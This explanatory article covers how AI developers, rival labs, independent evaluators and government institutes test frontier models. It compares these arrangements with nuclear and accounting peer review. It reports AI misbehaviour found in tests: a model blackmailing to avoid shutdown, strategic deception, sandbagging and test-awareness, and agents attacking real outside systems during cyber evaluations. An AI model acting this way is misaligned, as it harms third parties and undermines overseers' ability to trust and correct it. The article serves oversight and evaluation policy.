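# Testing AI models across company lines: evaluation by rival developers and by independent evaluators

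## Why AI developers are asked to let others test their models

In an external evaluation, people outside the company that trained an AI model test the model or examine how the company keeps it safe. The company is the *developer* and the outsiders are the *evaluators*, though OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls them "assessors". Rival developers, independent organisations and government institutes do this work. Most external evaluations have been short rounds of tests just before a model's release. But in autumn 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began to let evaluators work inside their companies.

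### What an evaluation is

Researchers who evaluate a model typically give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In a simple example that Anthropic made public in May 2025, its staff told its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to some emails. It could learn from these that the company would soon take it offline, and that the person responsible was having an affair. The staff then asked it to consider its next steps. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*.

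This was a *propensity evaluation*, which tests what a model tends to do when it has the chance. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. A capability test would have been pointless here, because nobody doubted that Claude Opus 4 could write a threatening email. In hacking or biology, ability is the main worry, because a person with bad intentions could use it. The two kinds of result also need different remedies. If a model is very good at hacking, its developer may train it to refuse such tasks for the general public. If a model lies or does things nobody assigned, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

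A good result on a test of what a model can do is no reassurance about whether it behaves as intended, or vice versa. The evaluation nonprofit METR recently assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that METR's summary explicitly leaves out whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals.

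Much of the work in either kind of test is *elicitation*, getting a model to show its full ability or its real tendencies. In the blackmail study, the researchers kept closing off the model's other options. The lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer for *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that if the model proposed emailing the chief executive, they added a line to its instructions saying, in effect, that the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch defended the method as a deliberate demonstration of what the risk looks like. In a July 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticised many tests of this type for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. The blackmail result is therefore good evidence that a model will resort to blackmail when its other options are removed, but poor evidence of how often this would happen in a real office.

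Models can also spoil a test by recognising it and behaving better than they otherwise would. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are now so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to learn how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from results that apply outside the specific settings of the test. He still thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

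Evaluators do not look only at models. In late September 2026 OpenAI listed four kinds of outside assessment that it would allow, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*:

- review of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run or a use of a model is safe enough
- tests of its most important safeguards
- capability tests in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement
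- investigations of serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions

### Why a developer's own tests leave doubt

Developers already run all these kinds of evaluations themselves, with the advantage of knowing how they trained the model and having full access to it. They also sometimes publish embarrassing results, as Anthropic did with the blackmail test it devised.

The problem with developers testing their own models is that one party makes all the decisions the result depends on. At a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation, Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the blog Freedom to Tinker.

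A developer's choice of tests can determine whether it finds harmful behavior. Anthropic's researchers removed the model's other options one by one until blackmail was nearly the only one left. A developer could as easily leave all the options available, see the model choose a harmless one, and report that the model is harmless. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that hopes to release next week may stop testing once the first results seem fine.

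Grading leaves similar room for judgment. If the model had mentioned the affair in its email without making an explicit threat, someone would have to decide whether that counted as blackmail. When there are thousands of responses, an automated grader, which is a model or program that scores the answers, usually makes that decision. A developer that writes the grader's instructions therefore also decides what counts as a pass.

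The developer then decides what the public learns. It usually reports its tests in a *system card*, a document released with a model, but NPR found that details of how it reached the results can be sparse. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

A developer gains from a good result, and hardly anyone in the industry disputes this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf cites that warning with approval and adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

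A developer's figures may still be right, but a reader cannot tell whether a reassuring result came from a hard search or an easy one. An outside evaluator can remove that doubt only to the extent that it takes over decisions from the developer. In the assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, METR worked without payment and approved the final text of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary first. I'd guess most readers would trust this more than Anthropic's word alone, but less than a report Anthropic had not reviewed or edited.

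Outsiders also bring specialised knowledge and think of ways to probe a model that its makers did not. Before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic contracted Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, to examine an early version. Quartz reported that Apollo found this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Anthropic's overall judgement was that the model's tendency to take misaligned actions was comparable to that of its earlier models. The two statements are compatible because Apollo's version lacked fixes that Anthropic made later, but a reader who had only Anthropic's summary would not have learned how the model behaved before those fixes.

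An evaluator can also check a developer's reasoning without rerunning the tests. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible, and gave METR drafts of the argument with and without the confidential passages. METR then published its own assessment, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### Four arrangements

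In a *lab-to-lab evaluation*, one developer tests another developer's models with its agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models this way in 2025. A rival has the skills and computing power to run the tests, but it also has an obvious interest in the results.

*Third-party evaluation* is testing by an organisation that is neither the developer nor a competitor. It is usually done under a contract for a set piece of work, like Apollo's examination of Claude Opus 4, and the contract need not involve a fee. The work can cover more than one model. For an exercise in early 2026, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and, after the developers approved what it could disclose, published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*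 (2026). METR designed the exercise to recur on a schedule, whether or not anyone is about to release a model.

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. Both companies call this *employee-like access*. The evaluators see internal tools and documents and talk to staff, much as the developer's own risk staff do. They can follow a model while it is still in training and ask why the company made its choices. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic in this way, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026.

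Another kind is *government testing*, in which a state institute examines models, so far mostly by agreement with the developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised in 2023 to share models with the British government. A year later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024).

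Developers often combine these. Claude Opus 4 went to Apollo under contract and also to the American and British institutes, all before its release. The evaluators that matter most in what follows are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that probes the most advanced models for dangerous abilities; Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she felt that a neutral third party should develop such tests, as she told Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.
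- Apollo Research specialises in whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research organisation whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.
- Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the analysis of what goes on inside a model as it computes an answer.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology.
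- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart, and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Neither developer had intended its models to do this.

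Both companies were running their own tests at the time, which an evaluator who receives only a finished product would not see. Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI later found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the setup that ChatGPT's users get. This result also comes from a self-test, so it is open to the same doubts as any other. But if it is roughly right, even a careful outside test of the product would probably have missed the problem.

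In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. That needed a law, but in September he offered a measure that a company could adopt at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the growth of their models' capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. He wrote that such evaluators can check a company's claims about its practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The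 Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Altman replied the same day, 12 September. He wrote that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", in a post reproduced in full in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). A few days later he gave as a reason that developers' earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models, and that attention now had to shift to what happens during development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

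Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in mid-September and added METR in October. At the end of September, Anthropic and OpenAI both signed a White House accord that includes a promise of outside auditors. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of work by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers agree with him, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

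Beyond the terms, Karpf questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all when a handful of companies are racing for customers and investors. Embedded evaluators do not resolve this objection, because a developer that admits them voluntarily can also choose them and limit what they do. Amodei seems to accept at least part of the objection. In November he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

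### What an arrangement has to settle

Anthropic names four conditions for outside evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model only pretends to be aligned. They need financial and operational independence, access that extends to how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish. These are sensible, but they mostly describe the evaluator. Developer and evaluator have more than that to work out between them, roughly in this order:

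1. Decide whether a rival, a hired specialist or a government institute should do the testing. Nuclear power and accounting have long experience of competitors who inspect each other, and the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic supplies some from AI.
2. Design tests that treat an unfamiliar model fairly.
3. Agree on what the evaluator may see.
4. Choose and pay evaluators in a way that leaves them independent.
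5. Protect trade secrets and stay within competition law when rivals cooperate.
6. Settle who controls what the evaluator publishes.
7. Judge whether a result is strong enough to act on.
8. Make sure that somebody does act on it.

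## Choosing between a rival, a hired specialist and a government tester

A developer that wants outsiders to test its model can ask a competitor, a specialist organisation or a government institute. They differ in their skills and tools, what they stand to gain, how much the developer will show them, and how independent they are.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. By that standard, no outsider, however it is funded, is fully independent when it tests an unreleased model by agreement, because the developer can end the access.

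| | Rival developer | Hired specialist | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Staff who build similar models | Long experience with one kind of test | Scientists and security officials, though few countries have many |
| Tools | Large computing resources and its own tests | Its own tests, often run through an API only | Its own test systems, sometimes classified facilities |
| Motive | Gains from a competitor's faults but fears retaliation | Wants a reputation for accuracy and also the next contract | Public safety, mixed with national and party politics |
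| Access to secrets | Little, since it could use them | Whatever the contract allows | Often deep, including models without safeguards |
| Independence | Takes no orders from the developer but competes with it | Relies on the developer for access and sometimes pay | Free of the developer's money but answers to ministers |

### The best case for each

The best argument for choosing a rival is that hardly anyone else can run some of the experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to estimate the worst case, in which a criminal retrains the model to give serious help with biological or computer attacks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), such experiments take infrastructure and expertise not commonly available outside the major AI companies. Anthropic or Google DeepMind could presumably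 have repeated the work, which was probably beyond a small nonprofit.

A rival also has a reason to search hard for faults in a competitor's model, since it may win customers if it finds them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes a broader case for such cooperation, arguing that governments are somewhat removed from the leading developers, so an important means of improving safety may have to come from the developers themselves.

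A hired specialist does not sell a competing model, and it can spend years on one type of test. The outside tests of GPT-5 included SecureBio's test of virology skills and METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a human would need. A specialist that works with several developers can also compare their models, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.

Specialists, however, depend on the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning they see a model's answers but not its internal workings. They rely on the companies' goodwill for this access and sometimes for funding. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation and nuclear power, in *Public vs Private Bodies* and warned that an auditor may be lenient if it hopes the same company will choose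 it again.

Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute (AISI) as prime minister, argued for a government tester in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework." A government institute does not need developers as customers, and its staff can hold security clearances. It can also work quickly. In April 2026, AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which the company kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. Security experts widely cited the findings.

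But governments have their own interests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that an evaluator's political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than its financial ones, which disclosure and recusal can manage.

### How a rival's motives can spoil a test

A rival that gains from a competitor's faults has a reason to exaggerate them. Its testers could narrow a model's options, as in the blackmail study, and then publish only how often the model chose the harmful one. Publishing the full instructions and the model's answers is a good defence, because others can then rerun the test and see how contrived it was.

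A rival can also learn secrets by testing a model, because the model's reasoning, its refusals and the details of its safeguards all offer clues about how to build a competing one. Even scrupulous testers cannot forget what they saw when they return to their usual work. A sensible developer will therefore show a rival less than it shows other testers, and the rival's test will be less thorough.

A rival may also be too lenient. If two developers test each other regularly, each may hold back criticism so that the other does the same. This temptation exists wherever competitors inspect each other, as they do in nuclear power and accounting. Leniency is harder to detect than exaggeration because there is no accusation to check.

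### An illustration of mutual silence

A simple repeated game shows when such an arrangement can last. The numbers are invented.

Two developers test each other's newest model in every round. Each always finds a real fault and either reports it publicly or keeps quiet. A developer gains *g*, for instance in new customers, when it reports its rival's fault, and loses *L* when its own fault is reported. Each developer values the next round at a fraction *δ* of the present one, so with *δ* = 0.9 a loss next round counts nine-tenths as much as the same loss now.

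Suppose that each developer stays silent until the other reports, and that both then report in every later round. As long as both stay silent, each gets 0. A developer that breaks the silence gets *g* at once, because its rival is still quiet. From the next round on both report, so it gets *g* − *L* each time. Its total is

*g* + *δ*(*g* − *L*) + *δ*²(*g* − *L*) + … = *g* + *δ*(*g* − *L*)/(1 − *δ*)

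Silence is stable if this total is no better than 0. Multiplying by (1 − *δ*) gives *g* − *δg* + *δg* − *δL* ≤ 0, which simplifies to

*g* ≤ *δL*

With *g* = 2, *L* = 5 and *δ* = 0.9, the condition holds, since 2 ≤ 4.5. A developer that breaks the silence gains 2 now but loses 3 in every later round, a net loss of 25 after discounting. The threat that keeps both developers silent is also credible, because once the silence is broken, each developer gains *g* by reporting, whatever the other does.

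Now add an outsider, such as a government institute that retests some of the same models. In each round, it exposes a developer's silence with probability *q*, and the exposed developer loses *P* in reputation. A developer that reports pays no penalty, and an exposure does not end the arrangement. Staying silent now costs *qP* per round on average, or *qP*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Silence is stable only if

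−*qP*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *g* + *δ*(*g* − *L*)/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying by (1 − *δ*) again and rearranging gives

*g* ≤ *δL* − *qP*

With *q* = 0.3 and *P* = 10, the right-hand side falls to 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. That is less than 2, so the silence breaks down. Breaking the silence now brings a loss of 25, compared with 30 for staying silent for ever.

With these figures, the outsider has to expose silence in only slightly more than one round in four, so it does not need to repeat every test. If the penalty were 5 instead of 10, it would have to expose silence in more than half of the rounds.

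The first condition also creates a problem for regular testing, which can give rivals a reason to stay silent. Two rivals that test each other once and expect no second round have no future favours to protect, but rivals in a permanent programme have many. With *g* = 2 and *L* = 5, silence needs a *δ* of at least 0.4.

The model leaves out a lot. Real testers sometimes find nothing, so a developer cannot tell whether its rival's silence is a favour or an honest result. Real testers can also report a fault privately and get it fixed, which helps users even if the public never hears of it. Every report in the model is true, so it does not cover exaggeration. Its two developers are equals, although a small company may have much less to lose than a large one. The model also shows only that silence *can* last. Reporting by both developers in every round is stable too, for any positive *g*, and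 the model does not determine which pattern they will settle into.

### What OpenAI hires specialists to do

Hired work varies in how much of the test the outsider controls. OpenAI distinguishes three forms.

In an *independent evaluation*, an outside team applies its own methods and arrives at its own claim about what a model can do. Before the release of GPT-5, such teams examined:

- how long the model could work on its own
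- whether it schemed, deceived or undermined oversight
- whether it could plan laboratory work
- how well it could carry out cyberattacks

OpenAI gave the teams early versions of the model and some of its own test results. The biology and cybersecurity teams tested the model with and without its safety measures, because testers can learn little about a model's ability from a refusal. Several other teams could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. This let them look for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects that it is being tested.

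In a *methodology review*, outside reviewers examine the developer's experiments without repeating them. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss. Over several weeks, it sent the reviewers test records and details of how it had retrained the model, and collected their recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a review can find a weak step in an argument, but the reviewers see only the developer's evidence, so they would have trouble noticing that an experiment was missing.

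*Expert probing* relies on the judgement of specialists. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, however harmful. The specialists scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. An expert may notice that a fluent answer would fail in a real laboratory, a problem that a test with fixed questions might not reveal. But the experts submit their scores through a survey, and OpenAI makes the overall assessment.

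An independent evaluation therefore leaves the developer the fewest decisions and is the most convincing of the three. OpenAI still keeps some control, because evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which it says is to protect secrets and ensure accuracy. The contract excerpts it has released treat both the output of unreleased models and the contract's own terms as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay every evaluator, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

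### How the British and American institutes test

AISI and CAISI both test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That November, the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

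In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of the government can join the tests and give feedback through a special task force, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Few hired specialists could offer both this level of secrecy and this level of access.

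AISI works with OpenAI and Anthropic to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems, according to its post *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its work with both institutes led to "concrete improvements" to its systems.

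A government tester can become close to a company it tests. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) widened its partnership with AISI from testing to joint research, and promised to share its proprietary models, data and ideas. Joint research helps AISI's staff understand the models better, but it also gives them something to lose if they anger the company. So far there is some evidence that they will publish bad news anyway. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

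A bigger threat to AISI's work came that same month, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI without explaining why. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* recounts that the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute that relies on volunteered models "has no teeth". It also gives the counter-argument that withholding one model may be a one-off decision rather than a policy.

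Britain regained its access in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked whether this would last and said that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In August, eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that he had defended voluntary testing but had not ruled out a law.

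CAISI has less protection from politics than AISI has from industry. Two former officials told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that CAISI's staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House, and critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring it prominence and money. It would benefit from both, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, it has no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

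CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has other dealings with the developers CAISI tests. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. A developer may hesitate to give testers a model if their findings could support a similar order.

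Most other governments could not run these tests. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model.

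Even at AISI, the best-funded of these institutes, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity evaluation in 2026. AISI disclosed the incident, and in October it described changes to its security and the work that remained.

### Which evaluator suits which question

Stein and colleagues suggest first considering how critical an audit is. An audit is critical when the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive, and the developer's claims are expensive to check. They would give such audits to public bodies or auditors those bodies appoint. For less critical audits, efficiency matters more and private auditors may do better. In aviation, for example, public bodies design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and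 a public body supervises them.

Their study records who does the auditing in nine industries and does not measure how well it works. It also leaves out rivals, since its four types of auditor are public bodies, auditors they appoint, auditors the company selects, and the company's own staff. Still, its logic fits what the three kinds of tester have shown so far:

- **Could the model help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid?** A government institute should test this, with the safeguards off. Much of the necessary knowledge is secret, and a detailed report could itself be dangerous.
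- **Does the model deceive people or do things nobody assigned?** A specialist with access to the model's reasoning is the best choice, because it can compare several developers' models by the same method.
- **Does the company follow its own safety rules?** This resembles ordinary auditing, so a specialist or an audit firm can do it, preferably under government supervision. A rival should not, because it would have to read a competitor's internal plans.
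- **What have the developer's own tests missed?** A rival is useful here, especially with a model that is already public. It brings a different set of tests, and it needs few secrets to run them.
- **How dangerous could the model become if someone with large resources retrained it?** A rival may be the only outsider able to repeat the experiment. If the developer will not allow that, a methodology review is the next best thing.

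One organisation can write a test and another can run it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, treat these as separate tasks, although they concede that the boundary can blur. A government could thus write the questions for a specialist to run. It also matters who receives the results. In February 2025 the American institute authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, to test models on its behalf. FedScoop reported that developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so a developer could withhold a bad result.

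A rival's report of no faults deserves more suspicion than its report of a fault. If the model is public, others can rerun the test to see whether a reported fault is real. But a rival that found nothing may have searched badly or held back as a favour, so another evaluator should repeat at least part of the work before anyone relies on that result to release a model.

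## How rivals inspected each other in nuclear power and accounting

American power companies have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Over much of the same period, American audit firms, which check companies' published accounts, reviewed each other's work. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress gave a public board the job of inspecting firms that audit listed companies. In both industries, as in a lab-to-lab evaluation, the people who best understood the work worked for similar companies. The schemes fared differently, probably in large part because a utility had to help pay for an accident at another company's plant, while an audit firm could pick up clients when a competitor lost its reputation.

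### How nuclear operators inspect each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its mission is to promote safety and reliability, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). A similar body, WANO, was formed after the Chernobyl accident.

On paper, INPO has hardly any independence from the companies it inspects, because they are its members and they fund and control it. According to an account of INPO in the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, INPO's board consists of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. The members elect the board every year, and INPO's president reports to it.

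About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes permanent INPO staff and operators, engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch crews at work, check maintenance and question staff. Because the loaned staff do similar jobs at their own plants, they can often tell whether people really follow a procedure. They also take good ideas home with them. This benefits the utilities, but an AI developer would worry that a rival's staff were taking its secrets.

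INPO gives each plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. It sends its report to the utility and publishes neither the report nor the grade. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the grades still reach every chief executive in the industry. At an annual conference, INPO's president showed them every utility's results by name. An executive whose plant came last had to sit among the people whose respect he presumably wanted most, and who knew that his plant could damage their businesses.

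Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and private but highly critical reviews, rather than to federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment.

Utilities face financial pressure as well as pressure from colleagues. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory. Devanney admires INPO and scorns the NRC, but his argument here is plausible, since an insurer that the utilities own would have little reason to cover a plant that refused inspection.

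The utilities also share the cost of harm to the public. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if a serious accident uses up the insurance of the plant where it happened, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute through "retrospective premiums". The NRC has discussed the potential burden of raising these premiums in a report to Congress. Devanney thinks the utilities founded INPO because they realised after Three Mile Island that they were insuring each other. Rees describes a broader fear that another bad accident anywhere could turn the public and politicians against every nuclear plant in the country.

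In INPO's early years, utilities had little to gain from each other's troubles because most were regional monopolies. A utility in Georgia did not win customers when one in Ohio ran its reactor badly, so it could lend the Ohio utility its best engineers with little harm to its own business.

### What the federal regulator adds

The NRC licenses nuclear plants, inspects them itself and can close them. Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, illustrates how much INPO relied on this power. INPO had criticised the plant's management privately for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president left soon afterwards.

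The Peach Bottom case casts doubt on the claim that INPO's effectiveness does not come from federal authority. Peer pressure may be enough for an executive who cares what colleagues think, but Peach Bottom's managers could ignore it until the regulator closed the plant. INPO and the NRC still work together. For example, the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) lists both as preparers on its title page.

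INPO's effect on safety is difficult to measure. Claims Journal reported that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% of the time in the three years before its 2010 article. The president of the industry's policy organisation called INPO a significant contributor to keeping utilities from harming the industry as a whole. But running time mainly measures reliability, and the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. No comparable group of American reactors operates without INPO, so nobody can separate its effect from the regulator's.

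### How audit firms reviewed each other

Auditors also adopted peer review under pressure. After accounting scandals in the 1970s, Congress considered a law that would have put them under an outside regulator. The profession responded by regulating itself (Lennox and Pittman, 2010, *Auditing the auditors*). Firms that audited listed companies had to undergo a review every three years.

A firm could ask the profession's institute, the AICPA, to appoint a team of reviewers, use an association of accounting firms, or choose another firm to review it. Most chose another firm. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) examined 1,001 reviews, 914 of which were done by another firm. The AICPA prohibited two firms from reviewing each other because it feared collusion.

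The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of the firm's working papers. They judged whether the firm had a sound system of quality control and followed it. They did not redo its audits. At the end they issued one of four opinions:

- *clean*, if they found no significant weakness
- *unmodified with weaknesses*, if there were significant weaknesses but no serious ones
- *modified*, if a weakness was serious
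- *adverse*, if the weaknesses were very serious

Unlike INPO, the AICPA published the results.

The Public Oversight Board, a private body with five members, supervised the audit firms' reviews of each other. It could set its own budget, but the money came from the firms' dues. According to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, asked it for special reviews of whether firms obeyed the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. In January 2000 an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the five largest firms, revealed more than 8,000 violations of these rules. In May 2000 the AICPA's section for firms that audit listed companies refused to pay for the special reviews, and the board had to stop them.

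The largest firms then agreed to more limited reviews. In July 2001 the board asked them for documents, which it still had not received by mid-January 2002. That month its members voted to dissolve it, partly because of the delay and partly because the SEC and the profession had left them out of discussions about a new system of regulation.

The scheme could expel firms, and in December 2001 it expelled one that had received an adverse opinion and then failed to take the remedial steps it had agreed to. But this power was of little use in the dispute over independence, because the largest firms could obstruct the board without rejecting any of its findings.

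### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron. Deloitte & Touche, a direct competitor, reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. It reviewed Andersen again in 2001, examining 240 audits from the year to the end of August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*.

Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its conclusions, Enron announced that it would correct four years of accounts that Andersen had approved. Deloitte then extended its review to a sample of audits at Andersen's Houston office, which had handled Enron and was not part of the original sample. It also checked Andersen's guidance and training on the subjects of the correction, such as special purpose entities (separate legal entities through which Enron had done some of its business).

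However, Deloitte did not review the Enron audits. Investors had already sued Andersen over them, and the AICPA's standards normally excluded audits that were the subject of a lawsuit. Enron went bankrupt on 2 December 2001 (Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, *Financial Oversight of Enron*, 2002). Around the end of the year, Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified opinion. It faulted the documentation of some procedures, communication with clients' audit committees, and the letters in which a client's managers confirm what they have told the auditor (Accountancy Age, *Andersen audits slated by DTT*, 2002).

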